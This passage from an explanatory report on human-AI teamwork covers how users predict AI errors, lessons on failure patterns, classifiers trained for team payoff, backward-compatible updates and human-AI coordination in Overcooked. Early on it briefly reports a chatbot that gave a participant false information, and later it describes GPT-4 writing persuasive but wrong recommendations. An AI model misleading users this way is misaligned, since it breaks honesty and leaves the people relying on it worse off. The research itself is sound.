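Some of the poor calibration may come from how it was measured. A score of 1 corresponded to the most extreme instructions the researchers had generated for a trait, which participants could not have known when they rated it from 0 to 10. Participants also gave only one rating for each pair of opposite traits, so expecting a chatbot to be too funny and not serious enough is partly the same error counted twice. The scores are also predictions, and when the researchers checked them against instructions written to express each trait to a set degree, the match was strong for empathy but weak for making things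 up. The researchers did not check participants' ratings against what the chatbots said in conversation.

About half of the participants saw a circular diagram of their chatbot's scores before they started chatting. They rated the diagram's helpfulness 6.0 out of 7 on average, and afterwards trusted their chatbots somewhat more than the other participants did (5.6 compared with 5.1). But they felt no more able to predict unintended behavior, revised their instructions about as often, and ended up with similar chatbots.

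The diagram did alert one participant who had asked for truth and honesty. It showed little weight on either, and the chatbot then gave the participant false information. It is unknown whether such warnings improve people's predictions in general, because participants rated the traits only before they saw the diagram. To find out, researchers would have to ask for new ratings afterwards and compare both sets with what the chatbot does.

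## Teaching people a system's failure patterns

Developers can tell users which kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong, instead of explaining single outputs, so that users don't have to work out where it fails on their own. Fixing the errors would be better but is often impractical. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) point out in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that fixing one failure can cause others, and that the training data needed may be expensive or hard to find.

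### From a collection of errors to a lesson

Developers begin by testing the system on a collection of cases whose right answers they know and recording which ones it gets wrong. They cannot discover the system's errors on kinds of cases that the collection lacks. The cases must not come from the system's training data, or the system will look more accurate than it is.

They then group similar cases. Some collections already have labels to group by, such as school subjects. If there are no labels, software can turn each case into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar cases have similar embeddings, so the software can look for clusters. The cases in a cluster may not share any feature that a person would notice.

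The next step is to pick out groups with many errors. *Teaching People LLM’s Errors and Getting it Right* proposes two measures for this:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct outputs in the group

Suppose the hospital classifier errs on 200 of 1,000 patients. It errs on 150 of the 500 patients over 60, so this group has a coverage of 75% and an error ratio of 0.43. It errs on 60 of the 90 patients over 80 who live alone, so this smaller group has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 2. A warning about everyone over 60 would cover most of the errors but make the doctor doubt 350 correct recommendations. The narrower warning would usually be right when it applied but would miss 140 errors.

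Each group then needs a description in words. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a program that finds groups and has a language model describe them. IntegrAI first gives the model 15 examples from inside the group and five from outside. It then finds the outside example that best fits the description and the inside example that fits it worst, and has the model revise the description to account for both.

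In one example, the group consisted of images of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After IntegrAI added a busy city street as a counterexample, the descriptions began to mention that the highway was clear.

Finally, developers teach the descriptions and test the learners on new cases. Learners may forget a description, apply it to the wrong cases, or remember it and not act on it.

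### Lessons that people write themselves

In an earlier study, people wrote the descriptions. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had crowd workers either answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let an AI answer. The researchers had examined a leading model's errors on this task but found only a few small groups of errors. So they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others.

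Fifty workers took nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, saw the right answer and the AI's answer, and studied two contrasting examples and a list of typical words. They then wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. In the test that followed, they could reread their rules but had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it.

Only 25 of the 50 wrote correct rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. One overly broad rule was that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about a smaller group, such as musicians. In a second group of 50, who learned from examples selected with LIME, 14 wrote correct rules.

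The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the right answer. Taught workers with correct rules averaged 62.8 and those without averaged 53.5, although the first group may simply have been more careful. Together they averaged 58.2, about the same as 50 workers who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers during the test, who averaged 57.6.

Workers who were taught the AI's failure patterns scored higher than untaught workers on questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6) but lower on questions they let the AI answer (50.7 compared with 57.8). Even workers with correct rules did not always follow them.

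### Traffic lights and exam questions

IntegrAI wrote the descriptions for the 2023 study. It looked for groups of cases where people should change how they use the AI, because they either ignored it when it was more accurate than they were or relied on it when it was less accurate. This required data on how well people did alone and when they chose to use the AI.

In each lesson, participants solved an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw a description of the group of cases the example belonged to, advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on those cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

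Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, participants decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the second, they answered four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw advice on individual cases during the test, based on the group each case belonged to.

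| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, advice on individual cases | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the descriptions may not have caused this gain. Another group got no descriptions and practiced with feedback on examples chosen by a different method. It scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons but was only about 2 points below the result with descriptions.

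The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Advice without lessons seemed to reduce accuracy, though this could be chance (p = 0.101). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little because the AI was so much more accurate than the participants, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people already had some warning. All participants had also read a summary of how accurate the AI and people were.

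### Warnings beside individual cases

Cabrera and colleagues displayed a warning whenever a description of a failure pattern applied to a case, so people didn't have to remember the descriptions or match them to cases themselves. They tested the warnings on spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 Mechanical Turk workers worked without AI, 25 worked with AI, and 25 worked with AI and warnings.

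The AI was simulated, and the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases in one weak group, and one of five in another. The warnings either gave the AI's accuracy for the type of case on screen or named two categories it often confused.

| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with no AI | Effect of warnings within the weak groups |
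|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher | None significant |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | None significant |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher | Higher accuracy on woodpeckers |

These overall gains measure the combined effect of the AI and the warnings. People with both did not do significantly better overall than people with the AI alone on any of the tasks. They achieved complementarity on the bird task, meaning they were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but they remained less accurate than the AI on the review task.

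Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a warning helps when people would not notice the AI's failure themselves but can correct it once they know about it. The woodpecker task met both conditions, since people could tell the two species apart without AI, but many accepted the AI's wrong answers when they had no warning. On satellite images, people were about 90% accurate alone and corrected the AI's errors without a warning.

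The warnings brought no significant improvement on reviews with many exclamation marks. There were only two possible answers, so participants could have been right on 80% of these reviews by reversing every answer the AI gave. Fake reviews were hard for people to judge, so participants may not have known what to do with a warning. People may also need to be told how to act on such information.

The researchers also think warnings made people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, because its errors seemed confined to known groups. This is plausible, but people with and without warnings did not differ significantly in their accuracy on ordinary cases or in how much they said they trusted the AI. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be short, cover only common or serious failures, and suggest what to do instead of accepting the AI's answer.

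### Whether language models have patterns worth teaching

Because the lessons on exam questions had failed, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* checked each step of the procedure, starting with whether the models' errors formed groups at all. It used the existing labels in parts of MMLU and in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school math problems sorted by curriculum standard. A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model was wrong on at least one case in three.

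The study found such groups. For GPT-3.5, all five math subjects in MMLU passed the cutoff, so users would only need to learn not to use it for math at this level. Two health subjects also passed and accounted for 37% of its errors in health. On MathCAMPS, five groups covered 38% of GPT-3.5's errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had only one group, which covered 11% of its errors, so a user who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of the other 89%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers note that developers may have to accept a lower error ratio to find any groups for more accurate models.

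They then removed the labels and tested whether software could rediscover these groups. In direct prompting, GPT-4o read all of a model's errors and described what they had in common. A method called D5 also showed GPT-4o correct answers for contrast. The other two methods, IntegrAI and Mapper Graphs, first grouped the cases by their embeddings. A language model rated how well the descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

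| Method | GPT-4o, school math | GPT-3.5, school math | GPT-3.5, MMLU math | GPT-3.5, MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper Graphs | no result | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting was the best method or close to it in every column. A score of 3 means a description misses important details, so most of these descriptions would be doubtful lessons. For errors in abstract algebra, IntegrAI produced a vague description about complex problem-solving and logical reasoning, while direct prompting mentioned concepts such as cyclic groups. The researchers suspect that poor descriptions contributed to the failure of the 2023 lessons. Their ratings measure only whether a method finds the known groups, so the ratings would miss any real pattern that the labels don't capture.

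### Why anticipating errors may not raise accuracy

The researchers also suspected that team accuracy was the wrong measure of what people had learned. They taught 20 people IntegrAI's original descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses on MMLU. Before and after the lessons, participants read the same 20 questions and said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain, without having to answer the questions themselves.

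Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary math, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The descriptions didn't mention moral scenarios or machine learning. Participants had learned that the AI was good at sociology and probably applied this to moral scenarios, where they expected it to fail 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards.

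This evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The study had no comparison group, and the participants, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw the same questions twice. The researchers also appear to have scored choices by whether they agreed with the lessons, which participants could not have known beforehand. Accuracy on the five of the 20 questions that matched no lesson rose from 0% to 63%, which alone would add about 16 points to the average score. The average gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the others, so much of the improvement may come from these five questions.

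Even if the lessons did help people anticipate errors, this would not necessarily improve their answers. Let p be the AI's accuracy on a group of questions and q the user's accuracy without it. If the group makes up a share s of all questions, a user who starts overriding the AI on the whole group changes the team's accuracy by

s × (q − p)

Suppose an AI is right on 40% of one type of question, and that type makes up a fifth of all questions. An expert who is right on 80% of these questions raises overall accuracy by 8 percentage points if she overrides the AI on all of them. A novice who is right on 35% lowers it by 1 point, even though she is correct to think that the AI will probably be wrong.

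Knowing that the AI is wrong also helps more when there are fewer possible answers. Someone who knows that the AI is wrong about whether an image contains a traffic light also knows the right answer. On a four-option exam question, she still has three options left, and if she has to guess, she will be right a third of the time. This may be one reason the 2023 lessons helped with traffic lights but not with exam questions, where participants answering alone were right 53% of the time.

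The 2025 study leaves open how to help people who recognize that they should not use a language model for a task but can't do it themselves. Outside an experiment, they could ask an expert, look the answer up, or leave the question unanswered, but participants in the 2023 exam task had to choose one of the four options.

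## What predictable errors are worth to a team, and what updates undo

When workers in the assembly-line game expected Marvin to be wrong, they always had the good alternative of pressing "compute". We can use the game's payoffs to calculate the value of recognizing an AI's errors and compare it with the value of higher accuracy.

### Fewer errors or recognizable ones

Suppose a user handles 100 cases. She gains 4 cents when she accepts a right answer, loses 16 cents when she accepts a wrong one, and gets nothing when she overrides the AI. One AI is right in 90 cases, but its ten errors follow no pattern. Her best strategy is to accept every answer, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents.

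A less accurate AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, but the user can recognize all 20 errors in advance. She accepts the 80 right answers, overrides the rest, and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. If she couldn't recognize the errors and accepted everything, she would gain 320 cents and lose 320, earning nothing overall.

Most users will miss some errors and override some right answers. If h is the share of the AI's errors that the user overrides, and f is the share of its right answers that she overrides, the less accurate AI earns her

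80 × 4 × (1 − f) − 20 × 16 × (1 − h) = 320(h − f)

This exceeds 200 cents only if h − f is greater than 0.625. A user who overrides 90% of the errors and 10% of the right answers earns 256 cents, so she is better off with the less accurate AI. If she overrides only 70% of the errors, she earns 192 cents and would do slightly better with the more accurate one. Being more cautious doesn't help by itself, since someone who overrides half of the errors and half of the right answers earns nothing.

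How easily users can reach 0.625 depends on the pattern of errors. Marvin's workers learned strict rules well but had trouble when errors fell on both sides of the boundary.

The example also assumes that the more accurate AI's errors have no pattern. If the user could spot five of the ten without rejecting any right answers, she would earn 280 cents, and h − f would have to exceed 0.875 for her to earn more with the less accurate AI. The result also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If it cost only 4 cents, she would earn 320 cents with the more accurate AI even if she accepted everything, as much as she could earn with the other AI by predicting its errors perfectly.

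### Training a classifier for the team

Developers usually train a classifier to be as accurate as possible on its own. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) instead trained classifiers to maximize the joint performance of a person and a classifier.

In their model, the person sees a recommendation and the classifier's confidence in it, and either accepts it or does the task herself. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses m points. Doing the task herself also costs c points of effort. If she is right with probability q when she does the task, she earns q − (1 − q)m − c on average. If she accepts a recommendation that is right with probability p, she earns p − (1 − p)m. Accepting is at least as good when

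p ≥ q − c/(1 + m)

In the main experiments, the person is always right (q = 1), a mistake subtracts 1 point, and effort subtracts 0.5 points. The threshold is then 75%, and she always earns 0.5 points by doing the task herself.

The classifier's accuracy in cases where it is less than 75% confident makes no difference, because the person ignores those recommendations. A developer can therefore let it get worse there in exchange for more right answers above the threshold. The training objective, which the researchers call expected team utility, reflects this. If r is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, each case scores

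(1 + m)r − m, if the classifier's confidence reaches the threshold

(1 + m)q − m − c, if it does not

With the values above, these are 2r − 1 and 0.5. The score is constant below the threshold, so a classifier that starts with low confidence on every input gets no signal about how to improve. The researchers solved this by starting with a classifier already trained for accuracy.

They tested the method on four real data sets and two artificial ones. The table shows the results for linear classifiers, listing the classifier trained for accuracy first and the retrained one second. The last column applies the actual payoffs, in which an accepted recommendation earns 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong.

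| Data | Accuracy | Expected utility | Points earned per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 73% → 48% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German loans | 75% → 74% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88% → 88% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 67% → 50% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Artificial ("Moons") | 89% → 87% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
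| Artificial ("Scenario1") | 86% → 69% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

The researchers also trained small neural networks on the same data. Overall, expected utility rose in ten of the 12 comparisons, but the points earned rose in only three, all on artificial data. On credit risk, the retrained classifier had low confidence in every case, so the person had to do all the work and earned 0.5 points per case, less than with the original classifier. Judging by the figures, the same thing seems to have happened with reoffending.

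Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what a program optimizes and the measure used to judge it, a known problem in machine learning. The mismatch may partly come from how expected utility scores accepted recommendations. Suppose a classifier makes yes-or-no recommendations with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Accepting them earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, more than the 0.5 points for doing the task instead. But under expected utility, each right recommendation scores only 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and each wrong one scores 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, so the average is 0.36, which is less than 0.5. Training for this score therefore favors a classifier that is unsure in these cases, even though confident recommendations would have been useful.

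To check whether a better training procedure would solve the problem, the researchers reduced each real data set to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier that earned the most points. It earned more than the classifier trained for accuracy in four of the six data sets. A classifier trained for accuracy is therefore not always the best one for the team, but the largest gain they found on real data was only 0.007 points per case.

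The model also makes the strong assumptions that the person always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff, is equally accurate in every case, and takes the classifier's confidence at face value. Real users may have little reason to trust a system's confidence, since it can be far too high. The experiments had no human participants, and Bansal and colleagues call for studies that include them.

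A user may also judge a system by the situation instead of by its stated confidence. The researchers suggest that Tesla drivers may learn to override Autopilot depending on the road, the weather and sun glare. Developers could replace the confidence threshold in the training objective with such a rule, but they would first have to find out what rule people use.

### How often people and AI do better together

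In the example with 100 cases, a user earns nothing if she always accepts or always overrides the less accurate AI's answers. She can earn up to 320 cents by deciding for each answer whether to accept or override it, which makes this an instance of complementarity.

The average result in experiments is worse than this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

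| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the more accurate of them alone. Combinations outperformed both on average only where people were better than the AI to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the tasks that Cabrera and colleagues used. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

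Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But they did not measure how well people could predict the AI's errors. Skill at the task could produce the same result without better prediction, because a skilled person is more likely to be right when she overrides the AI.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 results and the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well the combinations performed.

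The meta-analysis provides little evidence about what people could achieve with an AI they know well. Berger and colleagues found that such experiments usually give participants little opportunity to learn where the AI fails. The results in the meta-analysis also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

Many of the experiments measured only accuracy, which can hide complementarity. In the assembly-line game, a worker who presses "compute" every time is always right, so no team can be more accurate. But she earns nothing, while a team that relies on Marvin where it is dependable earns money. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers also consider time, cost and how much harm different errors do.

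Another approach is to decide in advance which parts of a task the AI will do, so that the user doesn't have to judge each answer. Only three of the experiments tried this. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the approach works.

### Consultants and a task that GPT-4 got wrong

Even people who can do a task well may fail to notice when an AI does it badly. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

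In one part of the experiment, 373 consultants judged which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer. The researchers designed and tested the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone gave it only the instructions and materials.

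| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on writing prompts | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants working without AI were right 84% of the time, so many of those who followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer could probably have found the right one themselves. Videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively did not help, and evidently did not teach consultants where it fails. The group that received them may have done worse than the other GPT-4 group (p = 0.08).

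Graders who did not know the right answer rated recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive, even when the consultants had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged this work by how well it was argued would therefore have had little warning of the errors.

The other 385 consultants worked on product development tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12% more of the tasks, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

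The experiment shows how much harm a misplaced expectation can do, but not how common such expectations are. The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, and no consultant did both kinds of task or had to decide which one to give to the AI. The researchers didn't ask the consultants to predict GPT-4's performance, so the results don't show whether those who failed had expected it to be right or had simply not checked.

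Newer models may solve the brand task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the frontier as expanding. This improves accuracy, but a consultant who had learned where GPT-4 failed would have to relearn this for its successor.

### When an update moves the errors

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a more accurate version of a system makes different mistakes. Another paper from the same year, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor whose classifier predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know about them, so she may accept bad advice that the old version would not have given.

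The 100 cases from earlier show how much this can cost. Suppose an update makes the less accurate AI right in 90 cases instead of 80. It now gets 18 of the 20 cases right that it used to get wrong, but only 72 of the 80 it used to get right. A user who keeps her old habits still accepts its answers in the same 80 cases and earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents. She also still overrides it in the other 20, so she gains nothing from the 18 answers that the update corrected.

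| Version and user's behavior | Earnings over 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Old version, recognizes all errors | 320 cents |
| New version, keeps old habits | 160 cents |
| New version, accepts everything | 200 cents |
| New version, recognizes all errors | 360 cents |

The update halves both the number of errors and her earnings, which fall to 160 cents. She can earn more than that by accepting everything, but she earns more than she did before the update only if she learns to recognize most of the new errors.

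Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to AI with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example, the compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9, which is no better than chance. The new version is right in 90% of all cases. If its errors have nothing to do with which cases the old version got right, it will also be right in 90% of those cases.

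If C is the compatibility score, a user who keeps her old habits earns 80 × (4C − 16(1 − C)), or 1,600C − 1,280 cents. Each additional percentage point of compatibility therefore earns her 16 cents. The formula does not include the new version's overall accuracy, because she gains nothing from the old errors the developer has fixed until she starts accepting the new version's answers in those cases.

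The score covers every case the old version got right, including any where a given user didn't trust it. A new error harms a user only in cases where she trusts the AI. The researchers also define this narrower compatibility, but a developer with many users may not be able to track when each one trusts the AI.

The score also works best for systems that always give the same answer to the same input. A language model with a 50% chance of being right each time it answers a question would, on average, have a compatibility of only 0.5 with itself. Developers would need to compare several answers from each version of such a model to separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation.

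### Testing and training compatible updates

The researchers used the assembly-line game again to test how updates affect people. Workers played 150 rounds, and after 75 of them Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update added no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right. A third group had the same error boundary before and after the update.

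The compatible update raised the workers' earnings. After the incompatible one, workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn the new errors. Their performance dropped after the update and then stabilized. They had little to gain from relearning, since the most a worker could earn in 100 rounds rose only from 320 to 340 cents. The experiment shows that an incompatible update can do harm, but not what would happen after a much larger improvement.

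Ordinary training can produce incompatible updates. The researchers trained an old version of each classifier on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000, without trying to keep the new version compatible with the old. The table gives the AUROC of both versions and the compatibility score, averaged over 500 runs.

| Classifier | Data | AUROC, old → new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
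| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Deaths in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Deaths in hospital | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old version had gotten right. But an old version trained on only 200 examples may be right partly by luck, so updates to a well-trained system could be more compatible. The published figures also don't include accuracy, so it is hard to tell how far these scores are from chance.

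To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. If L is the usual loss in a case, which is larger when the classifier gives the correct answer a lower probability, the new loss is

L + w × D

D equals L if the old version was right in that case and 0 if it was wrong. The developer chooses the weight w. If w is 1, errors in cases that the old version got right count twice as much as other errors.

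The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, either in all cases or only in those the old version got right. This worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

As the researchers increased w for logistic regression, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance, so developers could avoid some new errors without making the classifier much worse. Reaching high compatibility caused a greater loss. The researchers measured this trade-off only on data, so it remains to be tested how much the retrained classifiers would help people who had used the old version.

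### When a large improvement is worth the disruption

An update that disrupts users can still be worthwhile if the new version is accurate enough. With the same payoffs, a user who accepts everything from an AI that is 98% accurate earns 98 × 4 − 2 × 16 = 360 cents, more than the 320 she earned by recognizing all the old version's errors. The two options are equal at 96% accuracy. Above that level, she earns more than before without needing to know where the AI fails, and "accept everything" is much easier to teach than a new list of exceptions. New users benefit immediately because they have no old habits to give up.

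Existing users benefit only if they change their behavior. If the 98% version has a compatibility of 0.98, someone who keeps her old habits earns 288 cents, less than before, even though the AI makes a tenth as many errors. The developer should at least tell users that their old rules no longer apply.

If accepting a wrong answer cost 160 cents instead of 16, a user who accepted everything from the 98% version would earn only 72 cents, while a user who recognized all the old version's errors would still earn 320. So in high-stakes work, a large gain in accuracy may not make up for no longer knowing where the errors are.

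Bansal and colleagues consider two other ways to reduce the disruption, which they see as additions to compatible updates rather than replacements for them. Developers could retrain users after each update, but this takes time, and the changes may be too many or too complicated to summarize. Developers could also display the AI's confidence, but this helps only if the confidence is well calibrated.

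Users also need time to learn the new errors before the next update changes them again. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of language models into an index of their capabilities. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that models typically held it for about seven weeks.

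These figures show how quickly someone who always wants the leading model would have to switch. Many people stay with one company's models or use the model their employer provides, so their model may change less often. But a company can update a model that never leads the index.

For someone who does switch every seven weeks, even a clear improvement may not make up for its early losses before the next switch. Suppose she handles 20 cases a week, or 140 between switches, and each switch resembles the update from 80% to 90% accuracy. While she keeps her old habits, she earns 1.6 cents less per case than she did with the old version. Once she recognizes all the new errors, she earns 0.4 cents more. It therefore takes four later cases to make up for each case she handles with old habits, and she gains overall only if she learns the new pattern in fewer than 28 cases. In the assembly-line game,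 the worker who had to learn that Marvin was wrong about small circles was still making mistakes well after 28 cases.

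## Predicting a partner or opponent in games and shared physical tasks

The workers in the assembly-line game saw Marvin's recommendation before deciding what to do with it, so they only had to predict whether it was right. When a person and a machine act at the same time, the person also has to predict what the machine will do, because her best action depends on it.

Suppose a cook and a robot both have to walk around a kitchen island, and they will collide unless they go the same way. If the cook thinks the robot will go clockwise with probability q, her chance of avoiding a collision is q if she goes clockwise and 1 − q if she goes counterclockwise, so she should go clockwise if q is above 50%. Neither direction is an error in itself, so knowing the robot's error boundary wouldn't help her.

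The robot needs to predict the cook for the same reason. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) therefore treat a person's model of an AI system and the system's model of the person as separate, either of which can be wrong.

Wrong predictions do more damage in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an AI agent moves first and a person replies. In both, the agent chooses its move assuming the person will make the best reply, but the person makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In the cooperative game, where both receive the same points, the agent expects 8 and they get 1, the worst possible result.

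### Habits learned from copies in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study cooperation. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the team tries to deliver as many as possible in a limited time. The researchers designed five kitchens, including a cramped one where players easily collide and one where neither player can make and serve a soup alone.

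They trained agents for each kitchen by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns which ones earn points. Some agents practiced with copies of themselves (self-play), some with a varied group of agents, and some with a model of human play, a small neural network trained to imitate recordings of people playing together. The researchers had only about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They trained this model on half of the games and a second model, which served as a test partner, on the other half.

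The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test partner. The researchers then had 60 Mechanical Turk workers play in all five kitchens, with each worker paired with one kind of agent. Teams earned significantly more points with the agent that had practiced with the human model than with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the group-trained one (p < 0.01). These teams outscored both of the others in three kitchens and scored about the same as the better one in the other two. In some cases, they also outscored two people playing together.

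The agents trained without a model of human behavior had habits that people don't share. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually relied on both players going a particular way around for each part of the task, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

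People learned to anticipate some of these habits. A rigid habit can be surprising at first but easy to predict after a few minutes. In the cramped kitchen, agents carrying a soup always took the same route to the serving counter, even with a person in the way, so people learned to move aside. The StarCraft players similarly lured enemies away from the places where their helper failed. Carroll and colleagues suspect that self-play agents were at less of a disadvantage with real people than with the test partner because people adapted to the agents, while the test partner could not learn.

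The experiment measured points scored, not how well people predicted their partners. The researchers did test prediction in the opposite direction, and the human models predicted people's moves far better than the self-play agents did. The result is therefore mainly evidence that agents cooperate better when they model people realistically.

Another possibility is that the human model, which behaved somewhat randomly, simply exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because the group-trained agents had also met varied partners and still had the same problems, but they could not rule it out.

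### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, partners build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited supply of hints. Each hint identifies all the cards of one color or one number in the partner's hand.

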